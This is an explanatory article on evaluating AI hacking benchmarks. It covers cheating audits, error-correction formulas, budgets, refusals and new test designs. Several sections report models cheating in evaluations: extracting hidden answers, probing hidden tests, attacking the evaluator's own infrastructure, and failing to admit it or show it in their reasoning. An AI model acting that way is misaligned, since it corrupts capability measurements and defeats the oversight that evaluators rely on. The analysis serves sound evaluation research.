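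Who should bear the burden of proof depends on the decision. Kirgis and colleagues advise auditors to settle this first, because a few confirmed cases can establish a danger, while a claim about ability needs accurate counts. A buyer paying for a model that can attack systems can reasonably refuse credit for any flag without a demonstrated attack or a sound derivation. A regulator shouldn't treat the same flags as failures, because the model may have had the skill and not needed it, but can ask the evaluator to fix the exposed challenges and run them again.

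### AISI's analysis of cheating

In July 2026 AISI published an analysis of how often five models tried to cheat in its cyber tests. It used a model judge, which it calls a monitor, to review the models' actions and reasoning. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1%. The published rates for the other models were 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, which are consistent with 475 runs per model.

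These percentages count attempts to cheat, many of which may have failed, so they can't be subtracted from a score. AISI calls them lower bounds because the monitor may have missed cases, but they are lower bounds only if false alarms are rare, since each one raises the count. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on cheating that people had found by hand. That test probably overstates the monitor's accuracy, because it leaves out cheating that people overlooked. The post doesn't give rates for missed cases or false alarms.

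AISI also asked the models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious. They didn't reliably admit it, and they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. Sometimes they reported the action but said it was allowed, which AISI thinks may be a genuine misunderstanding. A model's account can therefore help an auditor find passages to read, but a denial is weak evidence that the model did nothing wrong.

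The models' written reasoning was not a reliable guide either. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for 87% of the actions that AISI classed as cheating, because it adjusts how much it writes for each action. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the violation in 40% of cases. AISI didn't have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. An audit therefore has to rely mainly on the commands and their outputs, which the harness records regardless of what the model writes.

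In one case, the evidence came from a security alert rather than the transcripts. AISI had accidentally set an impossible task. The model ran code on an external internet service to try to reach AISI's own test infrastructure, which triggered the alert. AISI says the attempt could have succeeded against a less secure system. Network and security logs are therefore a useful check on a transcript audit, particularly if a model might be able to alter the files that record its actions.

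AISI says it manually reviews transcripts for all its published capability results and that, to the best of its knowledge, it has caught every case of cheating in them. This is a stronger assurance than most developers give, and it covers scores such as GPT-5.5's on the expert-level tasks. But reviewers can't count the cases they missed, and AISI has published no error rate for its manual review. An outside team could measure one by planting transcripts that contain known shortcuts and counting how many the reviewers find. AISI expects cheating to become harder to detect as models improve, and says pressure to publish quickly could leave too little time to look for it.

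### Correcting for the audit's errors

An evaluator who knows how often an audit is wrong can correct the score with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies this formula to model judges. The formula uses the audit's sensitivity, which is the share of cheated passes it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of clean passes it leaves alone.

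The flagged passes are a mixture of cheated passes that the audit caught and clean ones that it flagged by mistake. If *c* is the true share of cheated passes, the share that the audit flags is

flagged share = sensitivity × *c* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *c*)

Solving for *c*, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) does, gives

*c* = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

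In a hypothetical example, a model passes 120 of 200 attempts, a raw pass rate of 60%. An audit with a specificity of 95% flags 30 of the 120 passes, or 25%. The corrected score then depends on the audit's sensitivity.

| | Sensitivity 80% | Sensitivity 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Cheated passes that the audit flagged | 26 | 27 |
| Clean passes that it flagged by mistake | 4 | 3 |
| Cheated passes that it missed | 6 | 27 |
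| Estimated clean passes | 88 | 67 |
| Corrected solve rate | 44% | 33% |

Removing the 30 flagged passes would give a solve rate of 45%. With the better audit, this figure is nearly right, because the misses and false alarms almost cancel out. With the weaker audit, it is 12 percentage points too high. Both audits flagged the same number of passes, so a reader who doesn't know the audit's sensitivity can't tell which case applies.

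The correction becomes unreliable when the audit is poor. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) attributes this to the formula's denominator, which approaches zero as sensitivity and specificity fall, so small errors in either change the estimate a lot. In the example with 50% sensitivity, the formula estimates that 44% of the passes were cheated. If the specificity were 80% instead of 95%, the estimate would be 17%, and at 75% it would be zero.

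Evaluators also estimate the two error measures from a limited number of human labels. Suppose the sensitivity of 80% came from an audit that caught 16 of 20 known cases. The true value could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%, which puts the corrected solve rate between about 38% and 46%, before counting any other uncertainty. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, handles this properly. It measured a judge's errors on 164 labelled pairs of comments, then recalculated the result 10,000 times with randomly varied error rates, so that the published range includes the uncertainty in those rates.

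*Catching One in Five* (2026) concludes that when an audit flags nothing, readers can't put any limit on the true failure rate without separate human data. The paper examines a model judge that checked automated customer transactions and caught only about 20% of the kinds of failure present. In one batch, the judge reported no failures.

Human data would help only if the judge's misses were random. If the judge had a 20% chance of catching any given shortcut, it would miss every one in a set of 14 or more less than 5% of the time, so a result of zero would suggest there were fewer than 14. But a judge that never recognises one kind of shortcut will report zero of that kind however many there are.

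The formula also assumes that the error rates are the same for every transcript, which is doubtful in a comparison between models. In AISI's tests, the GPT models mostly searched the internet and attacked other systems, while the Claude models more often got around the limits of their test environment. A judge that is good at spotting web searches would catch more of the GPT models' cheating and make the Claude models appear to cheat less than they did. Measuring the error rates separately for each model is safest, although it requires more human labels.

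*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also considers a method that depends less on the judge. People label a random sample of one model's passes, and the evaluator adjusts the share of shortcuts they find based on how often the judge flags passes in the sample compared with the full set. If the judge is poor, the adjustment can be small, and the estimate depends mostly on the human labels. This avoids the unstable fraction but requires a new sample for every model. Both methods estimate only how many passes were undeserved, and neither identifies which tasks the model really solved.

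### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

After the audit, the evaluator still has to decide how to score the cheated attempts. In the invented example with the better audit, counting the 32 cheated passes as failures gives 44% (88 of 200), and assumes that the model couldn't have solved those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes gives 60%, and assumes that it could have. Leaving them out gives 52% (88 of 168), and assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the rest, which is unlikely if it cheats mostly on hard tasks.

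METR (2026) ran into this problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to measure its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The test used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer, and in another it used its intermediate submissions to find out about the hidden tests.

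| How METR scored the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. The middle estimate is so uncertain because excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several long tasks, which matter most for estimating a long time horizon. The standard rule gives the narrower of the two intervals, but that interval doesn't account for the possibility that the model would have solved some of those tasks honestly, or that METR missed some of the cheating.

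METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

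## Checking budgets, refusals, repeats and ceilings

Even if an audit confirms that all of a model's passes are valid, the score can still misrepresent what the model can do. It is often too low, because evaluators cap the tokens, time or money for each attempt and safety filters cut some attempts short. With few tasks, chance can also raise or lower the score substantially.

### Token, time and money limits

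AISI estimates time horizons on a private set of hacking tasks and requires models to succeed 80% of the time, a stricter standard than METR's 50%. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that older and newer models could be compared. AISI acknowledges that this limit understates what the best models can do. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that with a limit of 50 million tokens, the estimated horizon of the leading models rose from about 2 hours to about 14.

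The 14-hour figure is the less certain of the two because it extends a fitted curve beyond the tasks that AISI tested. The longest of those takes an expert 12 hours, according to the earlier post. But the direction of the effect is clear, because a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. A model uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute and millions on an hour-long task, and it would use billions on a week's work.

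The token limit also affects how fast models seem to improve, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models released over the past year, AISI found a trend about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. For example, a doubling time of four months at the lower limit would be two and a half months at the higher one.

AISI and Irregular tested larger budgets together and found that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the share of tasks solved, so each further gain took twice as many extra tokens as the last. Even so, the average run at the 50-million limit cost about $10 and none cost more than $60, which most attackers could afford. An evaluator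 would spend more, because five runs on each of 71 tasks at $10 a run would cost about $3,550 per model.

Even a budget of 50 million tokens may be too small. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, report that all ten models they compared on 71 CTF tasks were still improving at that limit. But their threshold for "still improving" is low. With five runs per task, a model would meet it if two of its 355 runs succeeded in the second half of the budget.

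A larger token budget doesn't always help much. McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the budget from 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 points on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. On another benchmark, TerminalBench, allowing about a third more tokens than models use in the customary 3.3 hours added 1.3 points.

Spending limits have similar effects. Kassianik and colleagues recounted their Cybench results, including only successes that cost at most $0.80. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 55.6% under that cap, compared with 74.4% under the full $2.10 limit. GPT-5.5 lost only 2.6 points because it solves most challenges cheaply. The models weren't told about either limit, and a model told it had only $0.80 might have worked differently.

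A reader should check the limit on each attempt and whether the success rate was still rising when the runs stopped. Trend charts need the same check. In one of its cyber range comparisons, AISI gave newer models up to 100 million tokens but GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 only 10 million. This difference exaggerates any progress, though probably only slightly, since older models tend to stop improving early.

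### Tools, harness and submissions

A model's tools can affect its score more than its budget does. Kassianik and colleagues also ran a defensive test, in which models investigate a recorded intrusion by searching security logs. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 83.7% of the points with its tools and 18.9% without them. GPT-5.6 Sol fell only from 91.4% to 77.2%, perhaps because it had memorized answers from this old public test. A small drop in score when tools are removed can therefore be a sign of contamination.

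Changing the harness can change which model scores higher. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran the same models on SWE-bench Verified with two harnesses.

| Model | Score with nano-agent | Score with R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 31.4% | 34.4% |
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 34.9% |

DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2 look equal when run with R2E-Gym, the harness DeepSWE-preview was trained on, but Devstral-2 is 32 points ahead with nano-agent. Someone who saw only the R2E-Gym results would greatly underestimate Devstral-2.

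A harness also determines how many answers a model may submit and whether the model gets feedback on whether each one is correct. On five non-cyber benchmarks, McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 submissions per run, and scores rose by 6 to 17 points between the first submission and the best. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the gain was 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it.

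Such feedback is realistic, since a CTF competition's website rejects wrong flags and an intruder usually knows whether he has got in. Extra submissions inflate the score more when there are only a few plausible answers than when the answer is a long random string.

### Refusals and filters

Developers train models to decline harmful requests and add filters that block some of the requests the models don't decline. Most scoring programs record a refusal as an ordinary failure. Kassianik and colleagues counted refusals separately on Cybench, so readers can work out how each model did on the attempts it didn't refuse. Each model made 117 attempts, three at each of 39 challenges.

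| Model | Refused | Solved | Solved, as a share of attempts not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 110 | 100% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 0 | 101 | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 10 | 93 | 87% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 89 | 79% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 39 | 77 | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 106 | 11 | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 117 | 0 | – |

GPT-5.6 Sol's official score was 9.4%, but it solved every challenge it didn't refuse. Its true ability is probably between those two extremes, since a model may refuse the hardest or most realistic challenges and accept the easy ones. The refusal counts are also imperfect, because the program that detected refusals searched for phrases such as apologies and statements of inability, and may have counted some cases where a model simply gave up. The program also ended an attempt at the first refusal it detected, whereas a determined user would rephrase the request and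 try again.

After the researchers' account passed an identity check by OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 87.2% on the same challenges. Kassianik and colleagues decline to attribute the change to the check, because the runs took place on different dates and the service may have changed in between. Some other scores fell between the two sets of runs, which supports their caution. GPT-5.6 Luna went from 79.5% to 72.6% on Cybench, and Sol went from 91.4% to 78.8% on the defensive test.

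A buyer should check that the evaluator used the same kind of account the buyer will have. A regulator needs a score measured without refusals, because attackers may get past the filters, steal the model or pass the identity check. A low score with no count of refusals isn't evidence that a model lacks the skill.

Technical faults can lower a score in the same way. MiniMax M3 lost six of its 117 Cybench attempts to failed connections and garbled replies from the service that ran it, which lowered its score by up to five points.

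### How much chance can move a score

The 40 challenges in Cybench stand in for all the similar challenges that the benchmark could have included. If a model solves 20 of them, its success rate on that wider set may be well above or below 50%. The usual estimate of the uncertainty starts from the standard error:

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 40) = 0.079, or 7.9 percentage points

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 15.5 points either way, so the 95% interval runs from about 35% to 65%.

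Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that this formula breaks down on small tests. It gives a margin of zero for a model that solves all 40 tasks or none. In their simulations of 100-question tests, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend methods such as the Wilson interval, which standard statistical software can calculate. For 20 out of 40, the Wilson interval is also 35% to 65%, but for 40 out of 40 it is 91% to 100%.

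Suppose a second model solves 25 of the 40. It leads by 12.5 percentage points. If we treat the two results as independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −9 to +34 points, so the second model could still be the worse one.

Because both models attempted the same tasks, a more sensitive comparison can use only the tasks on which their results differ. The clearest case would be a second model that solved everything the first one did and five tasks more. If the models were equally good, each of those five tasks would be equally likely to be solved by either model, and the same model would solve all five one time in 16. That falls short of the usual one-in-20 standard for statistical significance, and in practice the evidence is usually weaker, because the weaker model solves a few tasks that the stronger one misses.

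Halving the margin of error takes four times as many tasks. If CyberGym's 1,507 vulnerabilities were independent, the margin around a score of 50% would be about 2.5 points. But they come from only 188 projects, and a model that understands one flaw in a project may find the next one easier. Bowyer and colleagues warn that related items make the true uncertainty larger than the simple formula gives.

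### Repeated runs and best-of-several scores

The same model can also get different results on the same task. On one office task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests models on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. Such swings partly cancel out over a whole benchmark. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of 12 set-ups ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, and each set-up's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The results still varied when they set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness in its output, to zero.

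Repeating runs reduces this part of the uncertainty but can't make up for a small number of tasks. Kassianik and colleagues ran each Cybench challenge three times, and their 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.8 was still 61.5% to 86.3%, nearly as wide as it would be after one run. Treating the 117 attempts as separate tasks would make the interval much too narrow.

Results from a small number of repeats are particularly hard to interpret on cyber ranges. AISI reports that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier version. Two equally good versions would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. The newer version also completed a second range, which the earlier one had never done, and this is better evidence of improvement.

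Evaluators can average repeated runs, count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, or count it only if every attempt does. For DeepSWE-preview with the R2E-Gym harness, a single attempt solved 34.4% of tasks on average. The model solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts and 15.5% in all five. If every task had been equally hard for the model, it would have solved 88% at least once. The real figure is lower because the model fails many tasks however often it tries.

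A best-of-five score is therefore not comparable with another model's single-run score. In this example, the scoring rule alone accounts for 18.5 points. The appropriate rule depends on the decision the score will inform. An attacker who can retry unnoticed needs only one success, so a regulator should look at the best result from several attempts, together with the cost of all of them. A company choosing a tool for nightly tests of its systems should care more about how often every attempt succeeds.

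### Saturated tests and false ceilings

A model that scores 95% on a 40-task benchmark has solved 38 tasks. A better model can gain at most five points, far less than the uncertainty in the score, since the Wilson interval for 38 out of 40 runs from about 83% to 99%. If the graders for the two remaining tasks are broken and reject correct solutions, a perfect model would also score 95%, and a score of 100% would be suspicious.

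Refusals can also create a false ceiling. All seven of GPT-5.5's failures on Cybench counted as refusals, so its score of 94% may leave no room to measure greater skill, and a later model could reach 100% just by refusing less often.

Private tests can also become too easy. Only six tasks in AISI's suite take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt within a limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt within that limit, and the sixth on every attempt without it. AISI says that without the limit, success rates are so high that it can't calculate a time horizon. Keeping the limit makes it possible to compare models, but the test then measures how efficiently they use tokens more than what they could eventually do.

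When a developer says that Cybench is saturated, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4.6, it means that its model passes nearly all the challenges in the developer's own set-up. This is a good reason to stop using Cybench to rank the strongest models. Such a result doesn't show that the models passed without using shortcuts like those Dreadnode found, or that they could break into a defended network.

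A benchmark that leading models have saturated can still help a buyer compare small, cheap models. The models that Kassianik and colleagues tested on Cybench scored between 25.6% (GLM 4.7 Flash) and 94%, excluding Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which refused all or most of their attempts. Saturation also makes problems with an evaluation easier to notice. When a leading model scores 9%, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, the evaluator knows to look for refusals or a fault in the harness.

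### What published studies leave out

Happe and Cito (2025), in *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security*, reviewed 19 papers on 18 hacking agents, published between 2023 and May 2025. Most didn't report enough for a reader to make the checks above:

- Limits. Only half gave a maximum length for each run. The limits ranged from 15 to 60 steps, or from 10 minutes to 48 hours.
- Repeats. The studies that gave a number ran each model between one and ten times, most often five. The review lists no number for four of the agents.
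- Progress. All of them reported whether each attack succeeded, but only six tracked the stages along the way.
- Cost. Ten reported what the runs cost in dollars.
- Baselines. The review credits one study with a comparison against human testers. A few compared their agents with ordinary scanning software, which needs care, since one popular scanner stops after a minute in its default automatic mode and is then easy to beat.

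Happe and Cito recommend at least five runs per model and at least 32 steps per run. They based these numbers on the averages in the papers they reviewed, not on a calculation of how many runs a reliable comparison needs. Five runs is a reasonable minimum, but the 32-step minimum is out of date. Irregular allowed 1,000 turns in its joint experiment with AISI, and success rates were still rising well beyond the usual limits. The review predates most of the studies discussed here, so current practice may be better.

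### Partial credit

When every model fails, a pass rate can't distinguish those that nearly succeeded from those that got nowhere. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026) therefore divided the ten challenges of their DeepRed benchmark into checkpoints, such as finding a password or getting a first foothold on the machine. In preliminary tests, no model captured the final flag of any challenge. GPT-5.1 Codex Max completed 35% of the checkpoints on average, the next best model 22% and the weakest 5%.

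These percentages count every checkpoint equally, so identifying a service earns as much as taking control of the machine. Most progress came in the first 20 of 60 permitted steps, after which the models tended to get lost. A model could therefore score respectably on early checkpoints without being able to finish any attack.

The scoring also depends on language models, one to summarise the transcript and another to decide which checkpoints the agent reached. The best pairing agreed with human raters at a kappa of 0.72, while human raters agreed with one another at 0.78. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. With a different summariser, agreement was worse than chance whichever model judged. Al-Kaswan and colleagues chose the best of 12 pairings using the same human labels, so it may be less accurate on new transcripts.

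Happe and Cito object that checkpoints assume a fixed route, while real attacks branch, so a model that takes another route may miss several of them. Scoring by the expected commands is riskier still, since a model may use a newer tool that the scorer doesn't recognise. They recommend defining each stage by its result. They also criticise Cybench's intermediate questions, because asking which file contains the passwords reveals what to look for. The 46.8% that o1-preview scored on those questions therefore partly reflects this help.

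Weighting the stages by importance solves one problem, but it also means that whoever sets the weights can decide which model wins. *Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing*, a student pilot by Ho, gave four models 30 minutes each to report the weaknesses of a business website. GPT-5.1 Codex Mini found 8 of 11 and Claude Haiku found 7, but after Ho weighted the findings by severity, Haiku led by 75% to 68%. Neither order is wrong. Ho doesn't treat the results as a ranking, because the pilot had only two scenarios and one run of each.

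### Cost per success

Irregular proposes dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. This cost per success is high at very low budgets because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. AISI and Irregular found this pattern on their difficult tasks. The lowest point indicates an economical budget for an attacker or a buyer, but an evaluator who stopped there would miss the tasks that models solve late.

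Cost per solved challenge can misleadingly favor a model that refuses many attempts. In the study by Kassianik and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest cost per solved challenge, $0.42, because the 106 attempts it refused cost almost nothing. The measure therefore means little without the success rate.

Definitions of cost per solved challenge differ as well. Kassianik and colleagues divide the cost of all three runs by the average number of challenges solved in one run. By Irregular's definition, GPT-5.5's $1.16 per solved challenge would be about $0.39. Kassianik and colleagues also leave out the computers that host the tests and the time of the people who review the results, which may cost a security team more than the model does.

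A larger budget doesn't help equally on every kind of task. On the defensive test, doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's budget from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score by only 0.9 points, well within the margin of error. Someone buying a model for defence therefore can't assume that a budget increase that helped on Cybench will help there too. Prices also change often, so reporting tokens as well as dollars lets readers recalculate the cost later.

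## Building or commissioning a test that measures more

Anyone who wants a better test than a published set of puzzles can choose from six designs. Each removes some of the flaws that distort scores but introduces problems of its own.

| Design | What it removes | What it leaves | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private items | Published solutions that a model could memorise or look up | Faulty graders, leaked files, unrealistic tasks | Outsiders can't check the items |
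| Live competitions | Published solutions, until the contest ends | The puzzle format | Nobody can repeat the contest |
| Generated variants | Memorised flags and details | Memorised methods | Faulty items in large numbers |
| Scenarios from real incidents | Isolated, single-step tasks | Simulated people and systems | Few items, each costly to build |
| Ranges with active defenders | The assumption that nobody responds | A simulated network | Scores that depend on the defender |
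| Real systems with no planted bug | The known bug and the known route to it | Success as a string | Tasks of unknown difficulty, some perhaps impossible |

### Private, live and generated items

Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports a significant rise in success on private challenges that models had almost never solved before. Memorization can't explain such a rise unless the challenges had leaked. But a lax grader or a flag left in a configuration file inflates scores on a private test as much as on a public one.

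Live competitions supply new challenges written by experts, along with human teams for comparison. CTFusion used them to look for contamination, but they can also serve as the test. Anthropic entered Claude in several during 2025. In Airbnb's contest for about 180 teams from technology companies, Claude solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour and was in fourth place. It solved only two more over the next two days and finished 39th. Reports of contest results therefore need to include when the evaluator read the scoreboard. Claude solved nothing in two harder contests that year, and those scores don't show how close it came.

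A model released a month after a contest has to enter a different one, which may be harder. Evaluators can partly correct for this by entering the same older model in every contest as a baseline.

Generated variants make memorised flags, addresses and file names useless. Because the program that generates them also plants the weakness, it can write a matching attack, run it on every variant and discard those on which the attack fails. Without this check, if 2% of variants are broken, a set of 10,000, the size of TarantuBench-v2, contains 200 bad items, and nobody will read the whole set to find them.

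Evaluators can also recombine old challenges. *CTFExplorer* (Rani, Milner and colleagues, 2026) puts 40 web challenges in one environment and leaves models to find the services and decide which to attack. This tests the choice of target, which Cybench does not. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, captured 11 of the 40 flags. But the challenges come from published sources, nine of them from NYU CTF Bench, so models may remember the solutions. Every target also still contains a flaw. The main results don't include runs on the same challenges one at a time, so they don't show how much harder the extra targets made the test.

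### Scenarios built from real incidents

Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* tests whether a model can carry an attack through many dependent steps. To build a scenario, the company studies a real incident and extracts the attackers' decisions and the obstacles they met. It arranges these as an attack tree, a diagram of the possible routes with the conditions for each step. It then builds a new network that poses the same problems with different details.

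The networks contain working websites, internal documents, old systems and monitoring tools that respond to what the attacker does. Simulated employees answer messages, and how cautious they are depends on their role. In some scenarios the model has to extract a password from a recording of a meeting. Irregular also records how a model fails, for example by choosing a bad route or losing track of what it has already done.

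Building each network afresh stops a model from reciting a known solution. A model that has read reports of the original incident may still recognise the pattern of the attack, although a human attacker could read the same reports. The simulated employees are a larger weakness, because a language model probably plays them, and deceiving a language model doesn't show that the tested model could deceive a person. Irregular concedes that no simulation fully reproduces real defences and human behaviour, and that its measurements of how errors build up over a long attack are still coarse.

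Such scenarios take a lot of work, so there are few of them. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 7 of 11 at least once, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, but its average success rate across attempts was 28%. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 9 of 10 at least once and averaged 59%, compared with 27% for Sol. With ten scenarios, each one changes the "at least once" figure by ten percentage points. The gap between the averages is more convincing, though an outsider would need the results for each scenario to calculate its margin of error.

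### Ranges with defenders

The Last Ones, the range AISI used for its best-known results, has no active defenders. An evaluator can add them in several ways, but more realistic defenders make scores harder to compare.

Human defenders are the most realistic, but by the tenth attempt they will recognise the attack, so later runs are harder than the first. In Sanz-Gómez and colleagues' attack-and-defence contests, a model's score also depends on how good its opponents are.

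Fixed alarms are less realistic but test every model under the same conditions. The company Irregular is planning challenges in which a model must reach its objective without triggering specified alerts or exceeding limits on requests. A developer could tune a model to avoid these alarms, so the evaluator should keep the list secret and change it periodically.

One set of runs can also yield two scores. Suppose a model completes an attack in 6 of 10 runs, and in 4 of those 6 it sets off an alarm before it finishes. Its success rate is 60% if nobody responds to alarms and 20% if somebody always responds in time. The second figure is approximate, because a model told that defenders were watching might have worked more quietly.

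Buyers don't have to build a range themselves. SpecterOps, a security company that supplied ranges to AISI, offers dozens of ready-made scenarios and builds others to order. Its paper *Enterprise-Scale Cyber Ranges for AI Evaluations* describes the company as a neutral party, but SpecterOps has a commercial interest in that claim. It is more useful that the ranges have known completion paths, because a tester can follow the path beforehand to rule out an impossible task as the reason a model fails.

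### FrontierCyber: real systems with no planted bug

Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* reported that Irregular published the design of FrontierCyber in June 2026 after six months' work. Unknown vulnerabilities can cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and FrontierCyber avoids this expense by making the model search for them itself.

Each challenge has three parts, all fixed before the run. The environment is a real system, such as a phone, a database or an image-processing program. The objective is an outcome, such as reading a protected file or keeping control of a device after it restarts. The configuration sets the model's starting access, tools, information and budget. In one phone challenge, the model starts with the access of an app that has no special permissions and must copy a file from the user's downloads.

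Irregular has a commercial interest in the result. It raised $80 million in September 2025 at a reported valuation of $450 million, and its clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*. Irregular praises OpenAI's commitment to testing in its reports on OpenAI's models, but it also includes less flattering findings. It rated GPT-5.6 Sol only slightly above GPT-5.5 and noted that the older model had already found the most severe of the vulnerabilities.

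#### Estimating difficulty beforehand

When evaluators plant a bug, they know roughly how hard it is to find. Nobody knows this about a real phone, so Irregular estimates it before any model runs. The estimate takes into account:

- the code: its programming language, its complexity and how much of it the model can read
- the system's history: how closely researchers have examined it and how often they have found flaws
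- the starting point: the model's initial access and the interfaces it can use
- the obstacles: the probable number of steps and the strength of the defences.

For a phone or router, staff start with the estimate for the most similar piece of software, such as a browser, and multiply it by factors for the point of entry, the objective and the device's settings. Each challenge then goes into one of four bands. After the runs, Irregular compares the predictions with what the models achieved.

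The results for Astra and Sol, on the same version of the benchmark, are a first test of the predictions.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 challenges | 34 solved (15%) | 86 solved (38%) |

If the predictions were good, success rates would fall with each harder band. But both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and Sol did about equally well in the first three bands. Chance could explain part of this, since two equally hard bands of 70 challenges would differ by nine points or more about a quarter of the time. It does not easily explain why Sol had no advantage on the Easy challenges. The estimates may describe what is hard for people better than what is hard for models.

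This matters because Irregular defines a model's capability as the highest difficulty level it can reach. Astra and Sol are equal by that definition, since Hard is the highest level either reached, but Astra solved two and a half times as many challenges. Until the levels are more reliable, the total number of challenges solved is the better measure of capability.

The zeros in the Elite band are also weaker evidence than they look. If the percentages are shares of challenges solved, Sol's 34 successes imply that the other three bands contain at least 195 of the 226 challenges, which leaves about 30 for Elite. A model with a true success rate of almost 10% could fail all 30 by chance. Some of these challenges may also be impossible, because nobody has shown that every system contains a usable flaw.

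#### Detecting and grading partial progress

Irregular places markers inside the systems, such as uniquely named files, database entries and apps, to measure how far a model gets when it doesn't reach the flag. For example, a browser shouldn't be able to list the other apps on the phone. If the name of a planted app appears in the model's reasoning while it is operating through the browser, the model has probably found a way past the browser's limits.

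Automatic checks detect the flag and some of the markers, and experts interpret the rest. A scoring model helps read the transcripts, using criteria based on examples that experts have graded. A run can earn partial credit for finding a promising point of entry, discovering a real vulnerability or building a component of an attack, but Irregular doesn't count any of these as a solution.

Unlike ordinary checkpoints, markers can record progress by routes that the evaluator didn't foresee. They still miss some progress, because a model may pass a marker without mentioning it, and AISI found that models often write little about their actions. A marker also shows that information got out, but not how. An expert has to read the transcript, because the marker would look the same if the name had leaked through the test equipment instead of the browser.

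#### Freezing the version

Real systems change while evaluators are testing them. Vendors repair flaws and researchers publish new ones, so a challenge can become harder, easier or impossible. FrontierCyber handles this with dated snapshots that hold the challenges, software versions, settings and scoring rules constant.

Information about a flaw can become public after the test's software is frozen. A flaw that was secret in June may have a published repair in September, and a model tested in September on the June version could read that repair. Irregular therefore treats two results as comparable only if both models ran on the same snapshot of the software at the same time.

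One of Sol's successes shows how recent a public clue can be. The model had to break out of a restricted environment for running code. In the project's public repository, it noticed a repair that the developers had merged 55 minutes before the test began, and it inferred that the installed version still had the flaw. It captured the flag about four hours into the run. The developers released the repaired version four days later. A real attacker could have done the same, so the success is fair evidence of danger. But the model didn't discover the flaw unaided, and a model tested before the merge wouldn't have had that clue.

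Sol's scores show the problem with comparing results from different snapshots. It solved 19 of 197 challenges (10%) in Irregular's first report and 34 of 226 (15%) in the second. The model had the same name in both, so the increase could have come from new challenges, a different harness or newly published flaws. Astra's 38% is almost four times Sol's first score, but two and a half times its score on the same snapshot.

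#### What the results don't separate

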